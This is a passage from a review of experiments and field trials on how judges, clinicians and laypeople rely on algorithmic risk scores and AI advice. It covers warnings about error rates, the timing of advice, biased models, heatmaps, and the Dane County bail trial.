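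Seeing the program's prediction shifted participants' own predictions slightly, mostly towards no new crime. The researchers had expected "will not reoffend" to be the more persuasive advice, because people are used to presuming innocence. The program also gave that advice more often. It predicted that 18 of the fifty would reoffend, when 24 did, and three-quarters of its mistakes were missed reoffenders. Those figures imply nine missed reoffenders and three false alarms, so the program was right about 38 of the fifty, or 76%. The 68% that participants read was correct for the program in general but understated its accuracy on the cases they saw.

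In a second study, telling participants after each case whether the defendant had reoffended did not make them follow the program's advice more, even when the researchers arranged for the program to be mostly right at the start. In a third study, paying participants for correct answers did not make them follow the advice more either, but paying them to follow it did. Participants could evidently follow the program when they saw a reason to, but they did not consider its record of being right enough of a reason.

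The stated accuracy of 68% may have discouraged them from relying on the predictions. Another research team, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, think that the admitted error rate of 32% probably contributed to the small effect. But the experiment cannot show this, because everyone who saw a prediction also saw the stated accuracy. Better evidence comes from the version of the warnings experiment that mentioned low accuracy, where this information made essentially no difference.

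### "20% wrong" and "80% correct"

Newer experiments had more encouraging results. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked people to imagine they were clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. Each tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which color was more common. For the first 60 samples, a simulated AI system displayed "positive" or "negative" above the picture. It diagnosed 50 of them correctly and was always wrong about one type, in which the two colors were split 60 to 40. People then classified 25 more samples without the system.

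The researchers wanted to know whether people would follow an AI's wrong advice and keep making the same mistake after the AI was gone. The table shows the share of wrong answers on the type of sample that the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are approximate because they average two groups.

| Experiment | What people read beforehand | Wrong with the AI on | Wrong with the AI off |
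|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI advice at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, with 175 university students, people who read "20% wrong" made the fewest mistakes, even though "80% correct" meant the same thing. Vicente and Matute therefore recommend emphasizing the error rate, but the experiment gives this advice limited support. The only significant difference between groups was between "20% wrong" and no information, in the second half of the assisted phase. The gap between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" could easily be due to chance. Vicente and Matute also cite earlier research by Kim and Song, in which people were less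 willing to accept AI advice when given either kind of figure than when given none, and the wording made no difference.

The students also guessed how often the system had been wrong, which was 17% of the time. Those who had read nothing guessed 22%, while the "20% wrong" group guessed 27% and the "80% correct" group guessed 35%. The group with the most accurate guess therefore followed the system's bad advice most often, so knowing the error rate was evidently not enough to protect them.

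In the second experiment, 198 people recruited online read that AI can help to reduce human error. Half also read that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. This warning cut wrong answers by almost half. But when the researchers repeated the test with 243 people, the difference while the AI was on shrank to three percentage points and was not significant. After the AI was turned off, warned people gave fewer wrong answers than unwarned people (15% against 24%). Vicente and Matute count this as protection because only the unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never had AI advice. However, the difference between warned and unwarned people was not significant, so the evidence for a lasting benefit comes mostly from the second experiment.

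Warnings sometimes worked with the tissue samples but not in the bail experiment, probably because the tasks differed. People working alone almost always judged the samples correctly, so if a warning made them look again, they could see that there were more dark cells than light ones. A second look at a defendant's age and record would not show whether he will reoffend. A bail decision also depends on how much risk a person will accept, whereas a diagnosis based on color has one right answer.

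If this explanation is right, warnings should help a nurse, who can examine the patient after a sepsis alarm, more than they help a judge. They might still help a judge if they described a fault she could check, such as criminal records that are often out of date. Wisconsin's five warnings concern the tool as a whole, and a judge couldn't tell from a defendant's file whether his score was wrong.

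### Seeing the score before or after deciding

Changing when people see the score could reduce anchoring without asking them to doubt it. Agudo and colleagues took their example from RisCanvi, a system that predicts reoffending by prisoners in Catalonia. Officials see its assessment first and then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although 18% of the prisoners it classifies as high risk go on to reoffend. The system does not display the 18% figure. Officials may have good reasons to agree with most assessments, so the high rate of agreement doesn't prove over-reliance, but the procedure never requires them to form their own view.

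To test whether it matters when people see an AI system's assessment, Agudo and colleagues gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases involving homicide, threats and trespassing. Each case had seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. Participants judged how likely the defendant was to be guilty, with incorrect support from an AI system. Half saw its assessment before they judged, and half gave their own judgment first. Across this experiment and a second one, the incorrect support made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it first.

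This is good evidence of anchoring, but it cannot show that deciding first is better in general. The system was wrong, so anything that weakened its influence was bound to help. If the system had been right, the same procedure might have made people less accurate.

Two experiments by the Harvard researchers Green and Chen used a more realistic tool, about as accurate as the ones in American courts (its AUC was 0.67, similar to those of COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment). In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), 554 online workers estimated the chance that each of 25 real defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Only some of the workers saw a risk score with each defendant's description.

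People who saw the score were still less accurate than the score alone, and they could not reliably tell when to depart from it. The more confident they were in their own performance, the worse they tended to do, and their opinions of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been. These findings are a problem for Wisconsin's approach, which leaves each judge to work out how much weight a score deserves.

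The same tool also affected predictions differently depending on the defendant's race, which appeared in the descriptions but not in the tool's formula. When the score was higher than people would otherwise have guessed, it raised their predictions 25.9% more strongly for Black defendants. People were 36.4% more likely to predict a risk above the score for Black defendants. Wisconsin's fourth warning concerns bias in the tool, so a judge could heed it and still not notice bias in her own use of the score.

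Agudo and colleagues describe the second experiment, in which Green and Chen compared ways of presenting the score. People's predictions were most accurate when they made their own estimate, then saw the score and could revise. They did better than people who saw the score first and people who never saw it. Deciding first therefore helped even when the tool was often right, which the Spanish experiment could not show.

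It did not protect everyone. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, reanalyzed these predictions and found that in 36% of them the person's first estimate was more accurate than the score. In 32% of those cases, or roughly one in nine of all predictions, seeing the score led the person to make the estimate worse.

### Showing the score only when it might help

Noti and Chen hid the score when it was likely to do harm. They trained a second model to predict, from the case and the person's first estimate, whether the score would be closer to the truth than that estimate. The score appeared only when this model predicted it would help, which happened in 37% of assessments. They tested this on 1,096 online workers, who each assessed fifty defendants, and compared it with four other arrangements.

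Accuracy here is 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested and 0 otherwise. Someone who predicts 30% for a defendant who does neither scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The influence figures measure how far people moved towards the advice when they saw it.

| When people saw the score | Accuracy | Influence of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
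| Every time, after their own estimate | 0.770 | 0.32 |
| At random | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 | 0.81 |
| Only when it was in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 0.79 |

The model's choices led to slightly better predictions than showing the score every time. The last arrangement did best, but no court could use it, because it requires knowing what each defendant will do. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

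Answering "50%" for every defendant would score 0.75, more than people scored without advice. In the full data, about 30% of released defendants missed court or were arrested. If the proportion was similar among the defendants in this experiment, answering "30%" every time would score about 0.79, more than people scored under any arrangement that a court could use. The participants had little skill at telling defendants apart, so advice may have improved their accuracy partly by bringing their estimates down to a sensible average.

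The gain also involved a trade-off between two kinds of error. People with the selective system wrongly predicted trouble for 23% of the defendants who caused none, compared with 38% for people who always saw the score. But they missed 51% of the defendants who did cause trouble, compared with 42%. The selective system would therefore suit judges who worry more about jailing harmless people than about new crimes.

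In the random arrangement, people saw advice only in cases picked at random, regardless of whether it would help. This advice had more than twice the influence of advice that always appeared (0.77 against 0.32), although both came from the same algorithm. People may have noticed it more because it was rare, or taken its appearance as a sign that they had made a mistake. Accuracy was slightly lower than when people always saw the advice, so the extra influence did not make up for seeing it less often.

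A court that adopted selective advice would therefore have to consider what judges might infer from the presence of a score. It would also have to ask judges to record an estimate for every defendant, and to explain to defense lawyers why one client's file contained a score and another's did not.

### From online workers to judges

None of these researchers recruited judges, although others have tested warnings and prompts on physicians. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue that laypeople are the better choice because judges differ in their experience with risk tools and in local attitudes to jail, which could distort a comparison, but random assignment would balance those differences among judges just as it does among laypeople. The difficulty of recruiting judges is a more practical reason to use laypeople, but the University of Alabama experiment on risk formats included 403 judges.

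Green and Chen said in their 2019 paper that using laypeople limited what their results could show about real courts. Agudo and colleagues, however, cite later work by Green and Chen as evidence that laypeople and professionals behave alike. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) argues that studies of crowd workers can still reveal general patterns in how people use algorithmic advice, even though crowd workers only make predictions while experts make decisions.

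The effect of timing seems likely to carry over to judges, since people commonly anchor on numbers and legal training doesn't obviously prevent it. The size of the effects may differ. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges can see things that never reach the algorithm, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and that irrelevant things like fatigue can also affect them. A judge with a full file and a defendant in front of her has more reasons to disagree with a score, some of them good, than someone who has read a few lines about a stranger.

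Wisconsin's warnings could affect judges less or more than they affected jurors. A judge reads the same five warnings in every COMPAS report and may soon stop noticing them, which would make them even weaker than they were with jurors. But she reads them as instructions from a court that can overturn her sentences, and unlike the jurors, she must explain which other factors support the sentence. Writing down these reasons might make her think harder about whether the score deserves any weight, or she might just supply them after the score has influenced her.

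## Experiments with doctors and other clinicians

Software that advises clinicians can display an instruction, such as "call the police", or only a description, such as "risk of violence". *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two in an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 lay people. Each person read eight summaries of calls to an imaginary crisis line about men in mental-health emergencies, and for each call chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent.

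The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. Some participants decided without advice. The others saw the output of a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text), either as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). For some groups, the researchers had trained the model to favor calling the police more often when the man was African-American or Muslim.

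Both clinicians and lay people were more likely to call the police for African-American and Muslim men when given biased instructions, but not when given no advice. Among clinicians given these instructions, the odds of a police call (the chance of making one divided by the chance of not making one) were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men. If clinicians called the police for 40% of white men, they would call for about 51% of African-American men. The odds were also 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. With biased flags, police calls did not detectably differ by race or religion.

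The wording also changed how closely people followed the model. The table shows how many times higher the odds of a police call were when the model favored calling. A value of 1 means the model's output had no effect.

| Participants | Model | Instruction | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Unbiased | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians | Biased | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Lay people | Unbiased | 2.87 | 1.18 |
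| Lay people | Biased | 3.82 | 0.99 |

Clinicians followed biased instructions but ignored biased flags, and that difference is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence that flags prevented racial disparities is weaker. For African-American men, the clinicians' odds ratio was 1.54 with instructions and 1.12 with flags, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of 80 or 90 people. The difference between instructions and flags was clearer for Muslim men.

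### Why the wording mattered

Adam and colleagues think that instructions encouraged people to accept the model's output without question, while flags left room for their own judgment. But part of the difference may come from when people saw a message rather than how it was worded. The instruction groups saw advice on every call, which pushed them towards the police on some calls and towards medical help on others. A flag appeared only when the model predicted violence, so flags pushed people only towards the police.

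Flags also made people follow the unbiased model less. It is unknown whether this made their decisions worse, because the calls had no right answer and the researchers measured decisions and disparities, not accuracy.

Adam and colleagues liken risk scores to their flags because a score does not suggest an action, but they note that some courts attach recommendations to scores. If their result applies to courts, "release with monthly reporting" would influence Mr Pruitt's judge more than his score of 5 would alone. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical article on decision support, gives another reason to prefer descriptions: they leave the user to decide what to do with the information. It also warns that descriptions still involve value judgments, and the word "high" is a good example.

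### The same advice from a machine and from a colleague

The source of advice could matter as well as its wording. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but the researchers attributed them to an AI system for some doctors and to an experienced radiologist for others. Each doctor received six correct suggestions and two wrong ones.

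The radiologists rated the advice roughly half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from AI, while the other doctors showed no clear preference. But the label had no detectable effect on either group's diagnoses, so the radiologists' lower ratings did not predict less reliance on AI. Diagnoses in both groups depended on whether the advice was right. Radiologists performed about 40% better with correct advice than with incorrect advice, and the other doctors about 38% better.

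Every doctor received advice on every X-ray, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of right advice from the harm of wrong advice. Each doctor received wrong advice twice. Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times, and another 28% rejected the wrong advice both times. Among the other doctors, 42% gave a wrong diagnosis both times and 17% rejected the wrong advice both times. Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who were misled both times "susceptible", but some of them may just have had two hard cases.

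The team later repeated the comparison with 223 doctors and the same X-rays, but with correct advice only (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*). The advice was labelled as coming from either "CHEST-AI" or "Dr. S. Johnson". This time the radiologists did not rate the AI's advice lower than the doctor's. Overall, doctors gave the correct diagnosis more often when the advice had the AI label, although the differences of 3% to 4% within each specialty could be due to chance. Because the advice was always right, accuracy in this study means agreement with the advice.

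The radiologists' ratings may have differed because the first experiment included wrong suggestions. Earlier research found that people forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's. For the correct advice that was comparable in the two experiments, doctors gave the AI an average rating of 4.96 when they also saw wrong advice and 5.28 when they did not. Average ratings of the human were nearly the same (5.28 and 5.26). The experiments used different doctors, recruited two years apart, so this comparison is only suggestive.

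In the second experiment, both labels claimed a performance record "on par with experts in the field". The experiment therefore compared a machine with a person, and its results don't show whether a claim of proven performance gives either one more authority.

### How much experience protects

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong advice did more harm. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer and saw ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

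| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong. A system that doctors have come to trust can therefore mislead them badly. The researchers chose the AI's errors and made them frequent, so these figures don't measure how often a real product misleads doctors.

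*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, gives less reason to expect experts to resist bad advice. It covers eleven studies of how experts and novices acted on AI advice. Experts followed the advice less than novices in four of them, and the other seven found no clear relationship. In four of five studies that compared opinions of AI, experts trusted it less than novices did or found it less helpful. Like Gaube's radiologists, professionals with a low opinion of AI may still follow its advice.

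### Heatmaps and a biased model

Showing the reasons for a prediction might help users spot a bad one. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases without a model and six with a model's predictions. In three of those six, the predictions came from a standard model, and in the other three they came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased.

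*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the University of Michigan's account of the research by Malcom and Smith, describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the chest X-ray that influenced the prediction. Clinicians were 73% accurate without the predictions, and the table shows how many percentage points the predictions added or subtracted.

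| Model | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two points of the loss, a gain that could be due to chance. The margin of error runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a moderate benefit is still possible. A heatmap shows which areas of an image influenced a model's prediction, but the clinician has to work out whether those areas are relevant. Some of these heatmaps highlighted low bone density, which is a sign of age, not pneumonia, and clinicians still followed the prediction.

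*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a similar result with 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. An AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a visual explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. In Gaube's second experiment, arrows on the X-rays did improve the diagnoses of doctors who were not radiologists by about 6%, but a senior radiologist had drawn those arrows, and the advice was always correct.

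The failure of heatmaps doesn't mean that the list of factors judges see beside a Public Safety Assessment score would fail too, because a factor such as "charge pending at arrest" is easier for a judge to understand than a colored patch on an X-ray.

### Ten sentences about a tool instead of five

Hospitals could also give doctors facts about the tool, such as its AUC. Stanford researchers tried this in a survey of 420 American primary-care physicians from May 2023 to January 2024. *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment* (Ryan, Yang and colleagues) reports the physicians' decisions, and *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports the physicians' confidence and opinions of the tool.

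The physicians read about a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of either depression or ADHD. They said whether she was a good candidate for an antidepressant or, in the ADHD version, for a formal assessment. They then read about a fictional AI tool called MedAssist. A five-sentence description covered how to use the tool and which patient records it relied on. A ten-sentence description added where developers had built and trained it, what data they had used, and its AUC.

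The longer description had no significant effect on physicians' confidence, their opinion of the tool or their decisions. Physicians who read it agreed slightly more with the statement "I am confident in this decision", but the difference was not significant after Kim and colleagues corrected for testing several outcomes. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to replace the word "validated" with validation results. However, the researchers did not vary how good the tool was, so the experiment can't show whether these physicians would have treated an AUC of 0.55 differently from one of 0.90.

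The tool's output, by contrast, changed many decisions. Some physicians saw that the patient was in the 95th percentile for "compatibility" with treatment and that MedAssist recommended it. Others saw that she was in the 52nd percentile and that it did not. ("Treatment" here includes a referral for assessment.)

| Physician's first opinion | MedAssist's recommendation | Changed their decision |
|---|---|---|
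| Against treatment | Treat | 67% |
| Against treatment | Do not treat | 18% |
| For treatment | Do not treat | 22% |
| For treatment | Treat | 5% |

Some physicians changed their decision even when the tool agreed with them, perhaps because they gave a rating at first and a yes or no at the end. Subtracting those changes gives a better estimate of the tool's influence. A recommendation to treat seems to have persuaded roughly half of the physicians who had opposed treatment, while a recommendation not to treat persuaded about one in six of those who had favored it. The first estimate is especially uncertain because it is based on few physicians.

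Ryan and colleagues suggest that physicians worry about legal liability if they ignore a recommendation to act. A simpler explanation is that being in the 95th percentile is a strong reason to treat someone, while being in the 52nd is only a weak reason not to. Because a high percentile always came with a recommendation to treat, we can't tell from the survey whether physicians were responding to the score or to the recommendation.

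Among the physicians who had been against treatment and then saw a recommendation to treat, only 27% said they would have decided differently without MedAssist, a much smaller share than the share who changed their decision. The physicians may not have noticed the tool's influence or may not have wanted to admit it.

### Learning from patients that a label is wrong

Users might eventually discover that a tool is bad by seeing what happens to their patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 105 self-described doctors a series of 60 fictional patients with a fictional disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. Participants decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

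The classification did not predict recovery. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating of its effectiveness was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In a second experiment, with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| Experiment | Patients' label | Share given the drug | Doctors' rating of the drug | Correct rating |
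|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly sensitive | 89% | 70 | 50 |
| 1 | Less sensitive | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| 2 | Highly sensitive | 78% | 68 | 0 |
| 2 | Less sensitive | 37% | 47 | 0 |

Doctors who followed the label also saw less of the evidence against it. In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and so saw how only about three did without the drug. Doctors could still see that treated patients recovered equally often under both labels, but most did not use that information.

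It may not have mattered that the label came from AI. Vinas and colleagues did not test a label from another source, and in earlier experiments they found the same pattern among members of the public without describing the classification as AI. Doctors' opinions of the system's reliability did not predict how closely they followed the label. Some deference was reasonable, because the doctors knew nothing else about the disease and their training normally teaches them to follow established classifications.

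The researchers did not say whether anyone had validated the system. They think the doctors probably assumed so, and would have paid more attention to the recoveries if the system had been "experimental". If they are right, the word "validated" may add little authority because professionals already assume that a tool has been validated, and saying that nobody has validated it locally, as Wisconsin's third warning about COMPAS does, could have more effect. Their experiments did not test this.

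Doctors and nurses can partly recognize bad advice when they have other information about the patient. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short cases each. An AI's recommendation was right in 10 cases and deliberately wrong in 11. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then found out whether it was right.

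Participants in the study by Choudhury and colleagues trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones, so lower trust did not reliably lead to rejection. They also rejected 16% of the right ones. They made the correct choice about 66% of the time, compared with 48% if they had accepted every recommendation. Choudhury and colleagues describe the study as a pilot, and most participants were nurses, who do not usually make diagnoses.

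### A traffic light beside the answer

A 2026 preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, reports a randomized trial of a more specific alternative to general warnings. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

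Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also read how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests, and saw an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each case. Each rating was the average of ratings from three other language models. Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in graded their diagnostic reasoning. The group with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

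This result is more promising than that of the bail experiment, in which warnings about the tool as a whole did not improve decisions. The light probably helped by directing physicians' attention to particular cases. But it also gave them new information, in effect a second opinion from three other systems, so the gain did not come from presentation alone. The researchers tested the light and the general accuracy figure together, so we can't tell from the trial whether the figure helped. Half of the cases contained a planted error, so the light had far more chances to be useful than it would with a mostly reliable tool.

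A court could copy the idea by marking scores that are less reliable than usual, for example because a defendant's records are incomplete or the tool predicts poorly for people his age.

### From diagnoses to risk scores

The experiments with X-rays, mammograms, ChatGPT and Choudhury's nurses all concerned diagnostic advice, which is about something already true of the patient, so a wrong diagnosis is a definite mistake. A 20% risk score, however, could be right even if the person is arrested. How much the radiologists' accuracy fell is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a bad risk score would do in court.

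Three of the other experiments used something closer to a risk score. Adam's participants saw a flag for future violence, the MedAssist physicians saw a percentile with a recommendation, and Vinas's doctors saw a category that predicted how patients would respond to a drug. Jabbour's clinicians saw likelihoods, as users of a risk score might, but for illnesses that patients already had. Adam's finding about instructions is the most directly useful for courts and hospitals, because they can choose whether to attach a recommendation to a score. The gap between opinions and behavior probably also occurs with risk scores, since it appeared with both diagnoses and predictions.

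The amount of reliance seen in these experiments may not carry over to hospitals. Participants saw one piece of advice at a time and had nothing else to attend to, whereas hospital staff can receive more alerts than they can consider. Kim and colleagues cite a review in which physicians overrode over 90% of computer alerts, apparently often because they were overloaded. When three out of four sepsis alarms are false, as at the Oregon hospital, a busy nurse may be more likely to ignore a true alarm than to trust a false one.

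## Trials in real courts, hospitals and admissions offices

Field trials, in which researchers change what professionals see during their ordinary work and record their decisions about real people, are rare. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) reported what they believed was the first randomized trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. None of the researchers discussed here varied a tool's name or whether it was described as "validated", so their trials can't test the scientific-authority hypothesis directly. The trials can show how much professionals rely on scores, which is the most reliance a label could be responsible for.

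### Dane County: a report in every second case

The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, at the hearing where a judge first decides on bail. A court employee numbered new cases in sequence, and staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case. They gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. The printout showed the scores, the age and criminal history they were based on, and a recommendation. Prosecutors did not know which number was coming next, so they could not influence which cases came with a printout.

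The judge could ask for a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, or a cash bond, which requires the defendant to deposit money. These are the results for 1,891 people, counting only each person's first case:

| | Without the report | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bond up to $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Cash bond above $1,000 | 11.2% | 11.9% |
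| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent criminal activity | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Imai and colleagues concluded that the report had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. The share of people asked for cash rose by 0.4 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from a fall of roughly 3.5 points to a rise of 4.3, which rules out a large effect but not a small one.

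The average could also be near zero if the judge relied strongly on the scores, because leniency at low scores could cancel out strictness at high ones. Imai and colleagues checked for this by comparing decisions at each score and again found only small differences overall, although some subgroups differed more.

People with higher scores got harsher decisions in both groups, including the cases where the judge never saw a score. The judge probably already knew much of what the printout contained, although someone who looked only at the cases with a printout might have concluded that the judge was following it. Every case included a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The prosecutor sometimes described the person's criminal record, and the defense lawyer sometimes mentioned a job or family nearby.

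Imai and colleagues also examined whether the report improved decisions. A useful report should make a judge stricter with people who would commit a crime only if released, and more lenient with people who would not commit one either way. The researchers could not directly observe who belonged to each group, because each defendant gets only one decision. They estimated the chance that each person belonged to each group by assuming that people with the same recorded characteristics who got different bonds were otherwise alike. That assumption is doubtful when the judge has heard about a job or family that isn't in the records, so they also tested how much the results would change if it was wrong.

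These estimates gave tentative evidence that the report made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for men who seemed risky. In the raw figures, 21% of women were asked for cash without the report and 16% with it. The data included only 400 women, so this gap could easily be due to chance.

The analysis covered only bail. A later paper on the same trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), explains that a judge in Dane County can also order a defendant to be monitored, take drug tests or stay away from someone, and that the type of bond does not determine whether a person leaves jail. If the judge had added monthly reporting to Mr Pruitt's signature bond because of the report, Imai and colleagues would have recorded no change. Their data were also preliminary, covering the first 12 months of a trial that assigned cases for about 30 months.

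The trial compared a whole report with no report, so it can't isolate the effect of the wording. If decisions had changed, the cause could have been the name, the scores, the recommendation or the convenient list of past convictions. Since they hardly changed, probably no single part had a large effect on bail in this court, unless another part cancelled it out. But only one judge took part, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025), and a different judge might have followed every recommendation.

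### Why the share of cases matters

Raji and Liu's main objection would apply even with more judges. Judges try to treat similar defendants alike. A judge who gets a report in only half of her cases may ignore it, because using it would mean judging even-numbered defendants by one standard and odd-numbered defendants by another. She might use it if she got it in every case, so the trial could underestimate the report's effect once the county adopts it for everyone.

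In the simplest version of their model, a judge's chance of following a recommendation she disagrees with depends on how often she has seen the tool:

chance of following = *b* + *a* × share of her cases with a report

Here *b* is her responsiveness when she almost never sees a report, and *a* is how much regular exposure adds to it. Suppose *b* is 10% and *a* is 60%. Suppose also that in 20 of every 100 cases the tool recommends cash bail where she would have chosen a signature bond, and that in the other 80 its recommendation matches what she would have chosen.

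| Share of her cases with a report | Chance that she follows a recommendation she disagrees with | Extra cash bonds per 100 cases with a report |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 3.2 |
| 50% | 40% | 8 |
| 100% | 70% | 14 |

The judge, the tool and the defendants are the same in every row. A county that ran a trial like Dane County's would measure an effect of 8 percentage points, but the effect would be 14 points once it adopted the tool for everyone. Raji and Liu show that the gap is always *a* × *d* ÷ 2, where *d* is the change in cash bail if the judge followed every recommendation. Here that is 0.6 × 0.2 ÷ 2, or 6 points.

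A half-and-half trial can also overestimate the effect of full adoption. If a judge has the time or jail space to act on only so many "high risk" reports, she will respond less to each one as they become more common. The same could happen with nurses and sepsis alarms. In a third version of the model, people respond less as they see more of the tool's mistakes. This version suits hospitals better than bail courts, where judges often don't learn the outcome of one case before deciding the next.

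There is little evidence on which of these patterns is most common. In Noti and Chen's study, online workers moved much further towards advice that appeared in random cases than towards advice that always appeared, which is the opposite of what the exposure model predicts. The workers were laypeople with no duty to treat defendants consistently, so judges may respond differently.

Imai and colleagues assumed that seeing a report in one case did not affect the judge's decision in another. They argued that this was reasonable because they had included only first arrests, and they supported it with a statistical test. Using only first arrests prevents a judge from remembering a defendant's earlier score, but not from forming general habits. The test checks for effects that depend on the order of the cases, while the share of cases with a report stays at about half. Raji and Liu point out that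 once a judge has settled into a habit based on that share, the order no longer matters, so the test would not detect the habit's effect on decisions.

They also simulated what would have happened in Dane County if several judges had seen reports at different rates. The estimated effect on decisions changed by a factor of up to ten for non-white women but hardly changed for white men. These simulations assume that judges behave as the model predicts, so they are not evidence that the real judge did. The data included only 154 non-white women, and an estimate based on so few people can change a lot for little reason.

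One remedy is to randomize judges as well as cases, so that some judges always see a report and others never do. This needs many judges, and Dane County's trial had one. Randomizing judges would also help with a second problem. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) describes how hospital doctors who see predictions for some patients may get better at estimating the risk of others. A judge could likewise learn from the reports that a recent missed hearing counts heavily, then apply this to the odd-numbered cases, where she has no report. The two groups of cases would look alike even though the reports had changed her decisions in both.

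### Postoperative nausea: from a number to a recommendation

Kappen's team had tried to avoid this problem by randomizing doctors instead of patients. They worked at University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands, where more than 40% of surgical patients had nausea or vomiting within a day of their operation. Anesthesiologists can reduce the risk by giving preventive drugs or choosing an intravenous anesthetic.

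The team's formula predicts the risk from age, sex, smoking, any history of motion sickness or nausea after surgery, and the type of operation and anesthetic. For example, it gives a risk of about 77% for a 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke, gets motion sickness, and is staying in hospital after abdominal surgery with an inhaled anesthetic. Researchers, including members of the team, had already validated an earlier version externally, but its AUC in Utrecht was only 0.62. The team adjusted the formula to local patients and raised the AUC to 0.68, about the same as for American pretrial tools.

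In the first study, researchers randomly assigned 79 anesthesiologists, who treated about 12,000 patients, either to see each patient's predicted risk on their screen or to work as usual. The screen would have shown "77%" for the woman in the example, with no recommendation about how many drugs to give her. Doctors who saw the risk gave about twice as many preventive treatments as the others and matched the treatments more closely to the risk. But 41% of their patients had nausea or vomiting, compared with 43% of the other doctors' patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

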